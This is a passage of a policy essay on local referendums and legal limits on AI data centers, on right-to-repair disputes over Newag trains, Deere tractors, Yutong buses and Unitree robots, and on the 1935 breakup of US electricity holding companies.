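| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers that want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
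| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory question in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission to use particular land for data centers | 5 | Nevada, Ohio | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Most of the 41 measures did less than ban data centers or halt all planned ones, although Mahoney writes that voters did one or the other everywhere except Harwood. Only 17 measures imposed a lasting ban, and 12 of those bans have exceptions. In Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities, for example, the ban covers only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, so a hospital could still build a small one. Nine of the measures were advisory.

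Votes took place mostly where opponents had already organized, so 40 out of 41 probably exaggerates how one-sided opinion is. But polls also show widespread opposition. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

### Grove City and Harwood

Voters in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, approved Issue 28, which requires voters to approve any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water per day. Almost every data center for training AI models would exceed the power limit, but so would some factories, and a large warehouse could exceed the land limit. The measure also sets standards that the city can enforce for a project's effects on the community.

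Issue 28 is a strong form of local consent because residents decide on each large project themselves. It prevents a council from being more generous to a developer on these projects than its voters would be. Residents also have to judge engineering studies and water plans during an election campaign, when both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

Harwood, a town of about 819 people near Fargo, had a different question on its ballot. In August 2025, residents learned that Applied Digital wanted to build a data center there called Polaris Forge 2. The next month, the city council approved it and rezoned 320 acres of farmland. Some residents felt "blindsided" and formed a group, Voices of Harwood, to change the city charter.

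A proposed amendment in a North Dakota town would have required an independent review of a large project's technical claims, more public information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence. It wouldn't have given residents a veto or affected the two buildings and 280 megawatts that the council had already approved. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

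That headline is misleading, since the existing data center would have gone ahead either way. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the review would have burdened other businesses and cost too much for a small city. The regional chamber of commerce and some residents paid for mailers against the amendment. Michael Swartz of Voices of Harwood told the Minot Daily News (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026) that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome, and that he would probably have voted against it if he had read only the summary. The margin was three to one, so it is hard to say how much the mailers and the summary mattered. Some voters may have seen little use in a review process that came after the big decision.

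### Port Washington and Monterey Park

Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes that Bonatesta counts before November. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 13,000, approved a rule requiring a citywide vote before the city creates another tax increment financing district worth more than $10 million. In these districts, a city uses the extra property tax from a new project to pay for that project's roads and sewers, instead of spending it on schools and other services. Port Washington had agreed to use this financing to support a large campus that Vantage was building there for OpenAI and Oracle. The rule didn't stop the campus, which already had its approvals.

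In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city east of Los Angeles, approved a citywide ban on data centers after residents objected to one that a developer wanted to build near homes. Construction had not started, so the ban could block that project, whereas Port Washington's rule affects only future projects.

### What each legal tool can do

Zoning is the most common tool. A zoning law divides land into districts and lists what people may build in each, so a developer usually needs the council to rezone farmland before building a data center on it. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters defeated four measures that would have changed residential land to industrial use. The US Supreme Court allowed this kind of direct vote in 1976, when it upheld a rule in Eastlake, Ohio, that required 55% of voters to approve a change in land use.

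A moratorium is a temporary legal ban on new projects of a given kind. It gives a town time to write permanent rules before anyone can get a permit under the old ones. All three of the Maine measures last six months because state law limits a local moratorium to 180 days, though a town can extend the ban if it is making progress on the underlying problem. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Courts are less likely to uphold a moratorium that a town keeps renewing without working on the rules.

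In most states, a zoning change or moratorium will not stop a project that has its permits and has begun construction, so the timing of a rule matters as much as its wording.

Voting down a tax break stops only projects that need the money. If a tax break is worth $100 million and the data center costs $10 billion, losing it adds 1% to the developer's cost. Many developers would pay that to avoid a delay. Rejecting the tax break still protects the town's budget, and holding a vote forces officials to explain in public what they would be giving away.

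A statewide pause keeps developers from avoiding local rules by moving to the next town, but it also binds towns that want a data center. In April 2026, Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium because the bill made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, where people wanted the jobs. New York has a statewide pause. In Texas, the governor's halt on grid connections has had a similar effect on large data centers, although it concerns whether projects are ready to build and gives towns no say.

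Pennsylvania reportedly requires a local government's consent for data centers. This gives townships a veto only if developers need the consent to build. If they need it only to get state money or a faster permit, a rich company can proceed without it. Older state law may also limit a township's power to refuse. Each municipality's zoning must allow every lawful kind of business somewhere, and in 2001 the state's supreme court ruled in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* that townships had no power under the planning code to impose moratoriums on development. Unless the consent rule overrides these doctrines, a developer could sue a township that refused all data centers and might well win.

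### When consent is hollow

A community can have a formal right to refuse a data center and still have little influence. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed a confidentiality agreement about a data center plan called Project Blue, so residents didn't know which company would use the site when county supervisors approved the sale of the land in June 2025. A company can have good reason for secrecy early on, since landowners will raise their prices if they know that a technology giant is buying, but that reason no longer applies once it has secured the land. According to the National Association of Counties' *Data center legislation surges as states shift from incentives to oversight* (2026), at least one state passed a law that year forbidding counties to sign agreements that keep information about large data centers from the public. The association counts 97 state laws on large data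 centers from 2024 to 2026.

Late disclosure has much the same effect as secrecy. Harwood's residents had about a month between hearing of the project and the council's vote. Completing an independent study of water and noise or collecting signatures for a referendum can easily take longer.

Developers can also sue when a local board votes against them. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a rural community in Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning land for a data center that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, claiming that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The board settled within weeks and allowed the project. In return, the developer promised about $14 million for local fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects. The township might have won in court, but a small township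 can't spend years on a lawsuit over a project worth billions.

Finally, a state can take the decision away from local governments. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that bars counties and cities from enforcing their zoning and noise rules against state-certified data centers. The county keeps only 30% of the property tax from these data centers. Texas counties have no general zoning power. County officials in both states told the National Association of Counties (NACo) that they have little authority over data centers, although residents still hold them responsible (NACo, *County leaders push for a voice in data center regulation authority*, 2026).

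Local votes sometimes exclude people affected by a project because they live in a different jurisdiction. A referendum in Memphis could not have stopped xAI from putting gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, although the exhaust crosses that line.

### What Washington can override

President Trump issued an executive order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for large data centers, mostly those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It told agencies to find ways to exempt such projects from full environmental review and to offer federal land for them. An executive order can't override a town's zoning, so a developer on private land still needs local approval, though it may get its federal wetlands permit sooner.

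Attempts to override state AI laws have mostly not been aimed at local limits on data centers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred state and local governments from regulating AI systems for ten years. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the bill would also have prevented local limits on data centers. The bill's definition of an AI system included hardware, so a company could have made that argument in court, but a judge might well have decided that banning a data center because of its noise doesn't regulate AI. No court considered the question, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

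Trump tried again in December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would replace them but leave state laws on data center infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that would, if enacted, temporarily override some state AI laws, according to ENR's *AI Legislation*.

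The Protect American AI Act, a bill from Representative Michael Baumgartner, was closer to what local opponents fear. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* says the bill would have given data centers special exemptions from laws that protect communities, and describes how the environmental law group and its allies stopped it. The account is one-sided because Earthjustice campaigned against the bill.

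The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting law that Trump signed on December 3, 2026, is the biggest change so far. It passed the Senate 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176, according to NACo's *U.S. Congress passes comprehensive permitting reform bill with key county wins* (2026). The White House promises faster permits, lower costs and more jobs in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

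The permitting law mainly affects federal reviews and the lawsuits that follow them. IFP's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer by a think tank that favors faster building, lists 12 topics in the version senators released in September, including environmental review, the Clean Water Act, endangered species, federal lands and power lines. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of five years. The shorter deadline could affect a power plant or pipeline that serves a data center, even if the data center itself needs no federal permit.

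Local zoning isn't among the 12 topics, so a ban like Monterey Park's should still hold on private land. Local governments have much less power over federal land, which makes up most of Utah. The Salt Lake Tribune expects the law to speed up data centers in Utah and make it harder for residents to fight them (*Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill*, 2026). The law also expands federal authority over power lines between states (EconoTimes, *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law*, 2026). This could weaken a state's power to refuse a line that a data center needs. Some Democrats opposed the bill over its changes to state and tribal authority (DiGangi, *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*, 2026).

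Supporters reply that the law makes data centers pay the costs they create for other electricity customers. Heatmap concludes that both sides exaggerated. The law helps data centers, but it isn't entirely in their favor.

Congress could go much further. In 1996 it passed a law that let local governments keep their zoning power over cell phone towers. But they may not effectively prohibit wireless service, or reject a tower over the health effects of radio waves if the tower meets federal limits. A similar law for data centers would probably invalidate most of the bans that voters approved in November.

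### Does consent limit concentrated power?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argued in a 2026 essay that fights over individual data centers miss the larger problem. In their 2025 book, *Rewiring Democracy*, they worry most about AI concentrating power in a few companies, and they want governments to build public AI models as an alternative. Blocking one data center doesn't change who owns the models or what the owner may do with them. Zoning lets a town ask about noise from the cooling fans, but not whether the computers inside help an agency cut off benefits.

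Their argument is stronger because developers can build elsewhere. When Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the Project Blue site in August 2025, the developer went ahead outside the city limits. The places that voted in November are about one in a thousand of the more than 35,000 municipal and township governments in the United States. Another town will usually accept a project, perhaps because it needs the money more or because its residents are less organized. Mahoney reports that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color. Developers could also build abroad. Abu Dhabi wants to sell computing to the world, and residents near its 5-gigawatt campus cannot vote against it.

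Limits on new sites could even help the largest owners by making their existing data centers more valuable. If scarcity let SpaceX charge Anthropic 10% more than the current $15 billion a year once their contract ends, SpaceX would collect another $1.5 billion a year without building anything. Big companies can also afford to apply in several towns at once and wait out a moratorium, while a startup with one site might go bankrupt waiting. But the companies with the most data centers also plan to build the most, so a shortage would slow their growth. Which effect is bigger probably depends on how widespread the limits become.

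There is also a national case for building. In the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*, Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, says America must build the "emerging chassis of AI" and not hand the win to China. The economic argument doesn't depend on China. Suppose that each year a data center would bring the country $100 million in benefits but cost its neighbors $20 million in noise, traffic and lost farmland. If the town gets only $5 million a year in taxes, it will sensibly refuse, and the country forgoes a net gain of $80 million a year. If every town reasons this way, the country builds too few data centers.

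But the developer could pay the town another $20 million a year, which would leave the town $5 million better off and the country's total gain unchanged. A right to refuse lets the town demand that payment. West Virginia's law weakens the town's bargaining position by removing that right and by sending most of the tax elsewhere. Payment is a less satisfying answer where a town is so poor that it would accept almost anything, or where the money goes to the council's favorite projects while a few families live with the noise. It also doesn't work for harms that money can't easily repair.

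Even unsuccessful refusals have changed projects. After Tucson rejected Project Blue, its developer switched to a cooling system that uses far less water. Saline Township lost its fight but still got the $14 million. Neither result reduced the companies' power over AI, but both gave local people concessions they wouldn't have had if the companies hadn't needed to ask for their approval.

Local votes may also have more combined effect than Schneier and Sanders's objection suggests. In an NBC exit poll quoted by Whalen, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Members of Congress who respond to those voters can regulate ownership and prices, which a town can't. The AI Now Institute argues that federal measures are most effective alongside stronger state and local control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez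 have proposed a national data center moratorium, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. The moratorium would stop developers from moving to another state, but not to another country. Existing owners would still gain from the shortage unless Congress also limited what they could own or charge.

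## Trains, tractors and robots: the right to repair

A town can refuse a data center before anyone builds it, but the buyer of a train or a tractor may find out only after paying that the maker still controls its software. Repair rights are meant to limit that control. Polish railways and American farmers have been fighting over them for years, and the same questions now come up with buses and robots.

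### The trains that wouldn't start

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in southwestern Poland. Four years later the trains were due for a major overhaul. Newag bid for the work, but the railway chose SPS, an independent workshop, because it bid less.

The trains wouldn't start after SPS had worked on them. RailTarget reports that when SPS tried to tow one away with a working train, that train stopped too. A workshop in Szczecin had the same trouble with another Impuls. The railway had to change its timetable and find replacement trains. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one. SPS faced penalties of several thousand zloty a day (probably $1,000 or more), so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

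They copied the software from the trains' controllers and worked out what it did. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes several conditions they found that could lock a train. One was standing still for more than 21 days, as a train in a long overhaul easily might. Another was being within map coordinates that covered the sites of independent workshops. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* says a train had to spend 10 days at such a site before it failed.

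One train locked itself every year on November 21, recovered on December 1, locked again on December 21 and recovered on January 1. A program that locked the train whenever the month was November or later and the day was 21 or later would produce exactly this pattern. An independent workshop had planned to service that train in November 2021.

Dragon Sector got other trains running by changing a stored setting. It didn't change the program, because a new version would have needed certification before the trains could carry passengers. The train with the date lock had no such setting, so Dragon Sector didn't fix it. Poland's computer emergency response team found the group's conclusions trustworthy.

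### Newag's denial and its lawsuit

Newag denies ever building anything into its trains to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing them. Its paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?", 2025) argues that the company had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and unreliable trains would hurt sales of new ones. The paper also blames SPS for taking on work without a license for the control software, and says that any train with altered controls should be taken out of service until the license holder has checked it.

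The 5% figure is weak evidence, since even a small part of a business can be profitable enough to protect. Newag had also suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. But Woźniak points out that Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. Newag had a legal reason to say this, because the EU's highest court has ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, and Newag argues that changing a setting doesn't correct an error. Newag's statement makes it hard to blame Dragon Sector for the locks, though it doesn't prove who wrote them.

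Newag is suing SPS and the researchers in a Warsaw court for almost 6 million zloty (about €1.4 million), alleging copyright infringement and defamation (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). At the first hearing, on August 28, 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private.

Official inquiries started slowly. Newag says the competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it saw the matter as a contract dispute in which the railway had failed to secure access to the software. After the press reported Dragon Sector's findings in December 2023, antitrust and law enforcement authorities took up the matter (Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*). In March 2024, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began an audit of a regional government's purchase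 of 17 Newag trains (*Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*). When the civil trial opened that August, no court or agency had publicly established who wrote the locks.

### John Deere's dealer software

Deere & Company, which sells John Deere tractors and combines, never denied that its dealers had better repair software than its customers did. A farmer could replace a broken electronic part, but the new part might not work until a dealer had used that software to pair it with the tractor.

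In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and several states sued Deere. The FTC alleged that Deere made the only software able to perform every electronic repair, gave the full version only to its dealers, and so gained an unlawful monopoly over repairs. According to the complaint, farmers waited longer and paid more as a result.

Deere called the suit baseless. Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere argued it couldn't monopolize repair services because it doesn't sell them. Its dealers do, and most are independent businesses. But a maker can profit from repairs it doesn't perform, for example by selling the parts. Deere also said it already gave customers a range of repair resources. According to PYMNTS, a judge let the case go ahead.

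The two sides settled on July 8, 2026, and Deere admitted no wrongdoing. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would run for ten years. It would require Deere to offer owners and independent shops the same repair capabilities as its dealers, on terms that take into account what farmers can afford. Those capabilities include clearing fault codes, resetting electronic locks and installing software on replacement parts. By December 31, 2026, they would also have to include diagnosis and reprogramming without an internet connection, which matters in a field with no signal. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, but Deere had promised to comply while the judge considered the order.

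FTC officials can inspect Deere's records on five days' notice and interview its staff. The order also covers future tools, but only after more than half of Deere's US dealer locations have them. Ferguson (2026) explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that a tool is past the trial stage by then. Deere could avoid sharing a new tool by giving it to half of those locations or fewer, though that would put the rest at a disadvantage.

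The order has other gaps. Some Deere machines have engines from another manufacturer, which the public version of the order calls Company A, and Deere needs that company's approval before it can share certain functions. The order is meant to return machines to factory specifications, so it doesn't give farmers the right to make a tractor do something new. It applies only to farm equipment in the United States, which leaves out Deere's construction and forestry machines.

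Farmers' own lawsuit led to a $99 million settlement in April 2026. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) warns that lawyers could take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That would leave about $48 million, or $240 for each of 200,000 farmers, before administration costs. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* quotes a repair advocate's higher estimate of $395, which he said was still less than the cost of one dealer visit for a typical 500-acre farm. Farmers who file claims will get more if many others don't.

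Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that farmers would recover 26% to 53% of what they overpaid, compared with the 5% to 15% typical of similar cases. The judge will hold a hearing on the settlement's fairness on January 19, 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Jared Wilson, one of the farmers who led the suit, has objected that the payment is too small.

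Few farmers have used the new tools so far. Tsai also quotes a WIRED reporter who found that Deere's repair service for owners had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. Many farmers may not know about it, and some surely prefer to call a dealer. Farmers who don't use the service can still gain from the order, because a dealer who might lose the job to an independent mechanic has a reason to charge less.

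### Remote access to buses and robots

Newag's trains had to go to a workshop before anyone could change their software, but makers of newer vehicles can often change it over a mobile network. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined the systems of two electric buses inside a mine, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other an older model from the Dutch company VDL.

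Ruter reported that Yutong had direct access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the system controlling the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive software over the air. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and said nobody could steer the bus remotely. The cameras weren't connected to the internet.

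Yutong replied that it follows local laws wherever its buses run, and that it stores data from European buses in Germany, encrypts it and uses it only for maintenance and improvements. This does not contradict Ruter, which was asking what Yutong could do. Ruter could cut the connection by removing a bus's SIM card, but the bus would also lose useful functions. Ruter decided to demand more local control in future purchases and to develop a way to inspect updates before they reach a bus.

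Robots raise the same issue. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Go1 robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree contained a remote-access service that the manuals didn't mention. It ran through another company's cloud, and anyone with the right key could see which robots were online and take control of them. The researchers counted almost 2,000 robots that had connected to it, some at universities.

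Unitree said that intruders had illegally obtained the key. It replaced the key, shut the service down and pointed out that it no longer sold the Go1. Later that year, Makris and Finisterre also reported a wireless security flaw in newer Unitree robots, including humanoids, which Unitree, unlike Tesla, already sells. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

An undocumented service like this is more worrying than Yutong's update system, because owners can't decide whether to allow a connection they don't know about. The Unitree case also weakens the idea that machines are safest when only the maker has the keys, since one leaked key exposed robots worldwide.

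### What a working repair right needs

An owner who wants to do without the maker needs five things:

- Diagnostics: the fault codes, manuals and software that show what is wrong.
- Parts, at a price that makes repair worthwhile.
- Software keys, which unlock the machine and make it accept a new part.
- Permission to modify, so that the owner can fix a bug or install another company's program.
- Operation without the maker's server, so that the machine still works if the maker shuts its server down or blocks the customer.

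US state laws mostly deal with the first three. Colorado's farm equipment law, in force since 2024, requires makers to supply parts, manuals, software and the means to reset locks. Oregon bans software that rejects a working replacement part, but only in consumer electronics. Legislators in 16 states introduced repair bills in 2026, according to RFD-TV's *Deere & Co. Reaches $99 Million “Right to Repair” Settlement*.

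A home humanoid might count as a consumer device in several states, but an industrial robot usually wouldn't. Minnesota's law defines digital equipment so broadly that a business there could argue its robots qualify, though the law excludes vehicles, farm machines and several other products.

US copyright law generally forbids people to break a digital lock, even on a machine they own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exceptions, and the current ones run until October 2027. They let owners get past locks to repair consumer devices, and to repair or modify cars, trucks and tractors. In the last round, repair advocates asked for an exception covering all commercial and industrial equipment, but got one only for food equipment such as restaurants' ice cream machines. The exceptions would therefore help someone who has a robot at home, but not a factory that uses robots. They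 don't require manufacturers to hand over anything, and selling tools for breaking the locks remains illegal.

The EU's repair directive has applied since July 31, 2026. Makers of listed products must repair them for consumers even after the legal guarantee has ended, and sell parts at reasonable prices. They may not use contracts or software to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate reason. The list includes washing machines, phones and vacuum cleaners, but not industrial or humanoid robots. It also excludes robot vacuums, because its entry for vacuum cleaners relies on rules from 2013 that leave them out.

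Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of almost any connected product obtain the data it generates and pass it on to a repair shop. The rules cover industrial and humanoid robots, and a business that leases a robot counts as a user. The data can show that a motor overheated, but it doesn't give the repair shop access to a locked controller.

| What the owner gets | Diagnostics | Parts | Software keys | Permission to modify | Operation without the server | Robots covered |
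|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere order | Yes | No new duty to sell them | Yes | No | Offline repairs only | Deere's farm machines only |
| Colorado farm equipment law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Farm machines only |
| US copyright exceptions | Owner may break locks | No | Owner may break locks | Vehicles only | No | Perhaps humanoids at home, not industrial robots |
| EU repair directive | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Neither kind |
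| EU Data Act | Data only | No | No | No | No | Both kinds |

These laws neglect the last of the five requirements most, but a buyer can still ask for it in the contract. Woźniak suggests that public bodies should get the source code, full documentation and permission to modify the software of any machine they buy. Newag also says in its white paper that railways should have secured licenses when they ordered their trains, so the two sides at least agree that the contract matters. Unlike a large railway, a small warehouse probably can't bargain for such terms.

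### Safety, security and trade secrets

Makers object first that a bad repair can kill someone. A train with badly adjusted brakes is dangerous, and so is a robot that no longer stops when a person steps in front of it. Newag says that SPS had previously fitted unsuitable wheels and brake discs to trains, and that a court confirmed the problem with the discs. If so, that is a good reason to license workshops and inspect their work, but not to let the maker decide which workshops may compete with it. Dragon Sector itself refused to alter the train's program because of certification.

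In a 2021 report to Congress called *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC found little evidence for most of the reasons manufacturers gave for restricting repairs. But that report dealt mainly with products such as phones and cars. The risk is greater with a heavy robot working among people, so anyone allowed to modify one should probably still need a qualified inspector's approval to change the parts that keep people safe.

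Security is a harder objection to answer, because thousands of repair shops can't all keep a secret, and a thief could use the same key as a mechanic. In 2022 Russian troops took Deere machines from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, and the Ukrainian dealer reportedly had them locked remotely. If anyone could have bought a key, the troops could have unlocked the machines.

The best answer is to give each machine its own key and let the owner hold it. A leak would then expose one machine rather than a whole fleet. The Deere order moves toward this by making users prove who they are and letting Deere require the owner's consent before an independent shop can work on a machine. Some risk remains because owners can also lose keys. Owners who want protection from theft could keep remote locks, as long as the owners decide when to use them.

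Makers also worry that competitors will copy their designs. Repairs usually don't require the source code, and the Deere order lets Deere keep its intellectual property. The Data Act lets a maker insist on confidentiality before it shares trade secrets. In exceptional cases, the maker may refuse to share them if it can show that disclosure would very likely cause serious economic damage. Letting customers modify a program is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because they have to understand how it works to rewrite it. But if the maker published instructions for controlling the motors and reading the sensors, customers could replace its program without seeing it.

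### A warehouse with 100 leased robots

Suppose a warehouse leases 100 robots from a finance company. Each one does $300 worth of work a day. The maker announces that it will stop supporting them and shut down the server that the robots contact every morning for permission to run. A new fleet will take 175 days to arrive.

If the warehouse has no repair rights, all the robots stop on the first day of the cutoff. The warehouse loses $30,000 a day for 175 days, or $5.25 million.

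Suppose the warehouse has all five rights. Two robots still break down each week, for a total of 50 by the end. Of these, 25 need only a diagnosis and an adjustment, 20 need a new part and a key to activate it, and 5 need a change to their software. If mechanics fix each robot quickly, the warehouse loses little beyond the cost of the repairs.

Taking away one right at a time shows how much each contributes. Without diagnostics, for example, the mechanics can't tell what is wrong with any of the 50 broken robots. The number out of service rises steadily from 0 to 50, averaging 25. At $300 per robot per day, that comes to about $1.3 million over 175 days.

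| Missing right | Robots out of service after 25 weeks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Operation without the server | 100, from the first day | $5.25 million |
| Diagnostics | 50 | $1.3 million |
| Parts | 20 | $525,000 |
| Software keys | 20 | $525,000 |
| Permission to modify | 5 | $131,000 |

The loss in the first row is the same as with no rights, because parts and manuals are useless while the robots depend on a server that no longer exists. Those 20 robots need both parts and keys, so a law that grants only one would not help them.

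The figures depend on the invented mix of faults. If the maker had left a serious bug in the last update, permission to modify could matter more than parts.

The warehouse leases its robots, so it also needs the finance company's cooperation, because many leases forbid the customer to open the machine. The Deere order treats lessees as owners, and the Data Act's rights also extend to them. But if a repair right belonged only to the legal owner, the warehouse would be paying rent on robots it couldn't fix. If the maker were also the lessor, it could take the robots back when the lease allowed.

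### What a repair right can't supply

With all five rights, the warehouse can leave the robots' maker and keep working. Even customers who never leave may get better terms because the maker knows they could. But the right to repair covers only the machine and the software inside it.

Some robots send camera images to a large AI model in a data center, and the model determines what they do next. If the maker shuts the model down, a mechanic with every key and manual can get the robot's wheels and arms working again, but the robot still won't be able to follow an instruction to clear a blocked aisle. If the model runs inside the robot, a warehouse can keep using its copy, as the US Defense Department could with an installed copy of Claude. But the copy won't be updated to handle new products or get the improvements that competitors' robots receive. Training a replacement takes data, specialists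 and far more computing power than a warehouse has.

The warehouse could rent another company's model if it had permission to modify the robots to work with that model. Suppose each robot needs an answer every second for 16 hours a day. The fleet would send 5.76 million requests a day. At a tenth of a cent each, these would cost $5,760, almost a fifth of the value of the robots' work. A smaller open model on the warehouse's own computers might cost less, if it could do the job. A rental supplier could also raise its price or end the service, and a right to repair robots doesn't oblige a cloud company to keep selling computing power.

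## Breaking up the US electricity holding companies

Repair rights help customers do without a machine's maker, but they don't limit what else the maker may own. In 1935 the US Congress imposed such a limit on the holding companies that controlled most of the country's electricity. The Public Utility Holding Company Act required them to sell hundreds of companies and stayed in force for 70 years.

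### How a small stake controlled a large system

A holding company exists mainly to own shares in other companies. In the 1920s, promoters stacked holding companies on top of one another in structures called pyramids. The owner of the top company needed only enough voting shares to control each level, and most of the money came from investors who had no vote.

Suppose an electric utility has $100 million in power plants and lines. It raised $50 million from bonds, $25 million from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend but carry no vote, and $25 million from voting common shares. A holding company can control the utility by buying just over half of the common shares for about $12.5 million. If the holding company raises that money in the same proportions, a second holding company can control it by buying just over half of its common shares.

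| Company | Assets | Voting shares | Cost of half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | $100 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| First holding company | $12.5 million | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Second holding company | $1.6 million | $390,000 | $195,000 |

Each layer divides the cost of control by eight, so $195,000 at the top is enough to command a $100 million utility.

The layers also magnify profits and losses. If the utility earns $6 million a year, its bonds pay 5% and its preferred shares pay 6%, the common shares earn 8%. With the same rates at every level, the first holding company's common shares earn 16% and the second's earn 48%. But if the utility's earnings fall by a third, nothing is left for its common shares. The utility can still pay its bondholders, but both holding companies have no income and default on their bonds.

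Samuel Insull ran one of the largest holding company groups, which operated in 32 states and also owned textile mills, ice houses and a hotel. The Energy Information Administration's *The Changing Structure of the Electric Power Industry* traces one of its chains of ownership. Insull's interests held 69% of one investment company and 64% of another, which together held 28% of the votes in Middle West Utilities. Middle West owned 99% of a company that owned 93% of another, which owned all of Seaboard Public Service. Seaboard owned five utilities and an ice company. Multiplying these stakes gives Insull's interests only about 17% of Seaboard's voting shares, and voting shares were usually a small part of each company's capital.

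Other pyramids had more layers. Howard Hopson's Associated Gas and Electric had 12 companies in a single chain, according to Huitt's *Natural Gas Regulation Under the Holding Company Act*. Musk separates voting power from investment more simply, through shares that carry ten votes each, and he owns a much larger part of SpaceX than most of these promoters owned of their systems.

### Why states couldn't regulate them

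The Federal Trade Commission investigated the electricity industry from 1928 to 1935 and filled 101 volumes. It found that 16 holding-company groups generated 76.4% of the electricity from private utilities between 1929 and 1932, and that three of them generated 44.5%. In five of the holding-company systems in 1931, the controlling shareholders held common stock worth less than 1% of the system's assets. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies*, a 1995 staff study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, reports these figures.

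Most utilities were already local monopolies, so the national shares didn't mean that customers had lost a choice of supplier. State regulators were supposed to protect customers, but they had authority only over the utilities at the bottom of the pyramid. Suppose a parent company charges its utility $300,000 for engineering work that cost $100,000. The state sets electricity prices high enough to cover the utility's costs, so customers pay the extra $200,000. To challenge the charge, the regulator needs the parent's accounts, which are in another state. The FTC found that some parents made profits of 50% to more than 300% of cost on such services.

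The Supreme Court had also narrowed what states could do. By 1935 it had struck down nearly 200 laws that regulated economic activity, and in 1927 it had ruled that states couldn't regulate wholesale electricity sales across state lines. The federal power regulator did little more than license dams.

Then the Depression cut the utilities' earnings and, as one would expect from the worked example, many holding companies could not pay their debts. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 went bankrupt, and another 23 missed interest payments and asked their investors to accept new terms. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish most holding companies. In a message to Congress quoted in *PUHCA's Gone* (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006), he said that regulation had little chance against "private empires within the Nation."

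### What the Act prohibited

The law generally treated any company with at least 10% of a utility's voting shares as a holding company. Holding companies had to register with the SEC unless they qualified for an exemption, for example because they operated mainly in one state. Registered companies needed the SEC's approval to issue securities or buy other businesses. They had to provide services to their own utilities at cost and couldn't borrow from them.

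Section 11, which critics called the "death sentence," required the breakup. It limited each group to a single integrated system, meaning connected or coordinated utilities in one region. A group could keep an additional system only if that system would lose substantial savings by becoming independent, it lay in the same or an adjoining state, and the combined systems weren't too big for local management or effective regulation. Section 11 also allowed at most two layers of holding companies above a utility.

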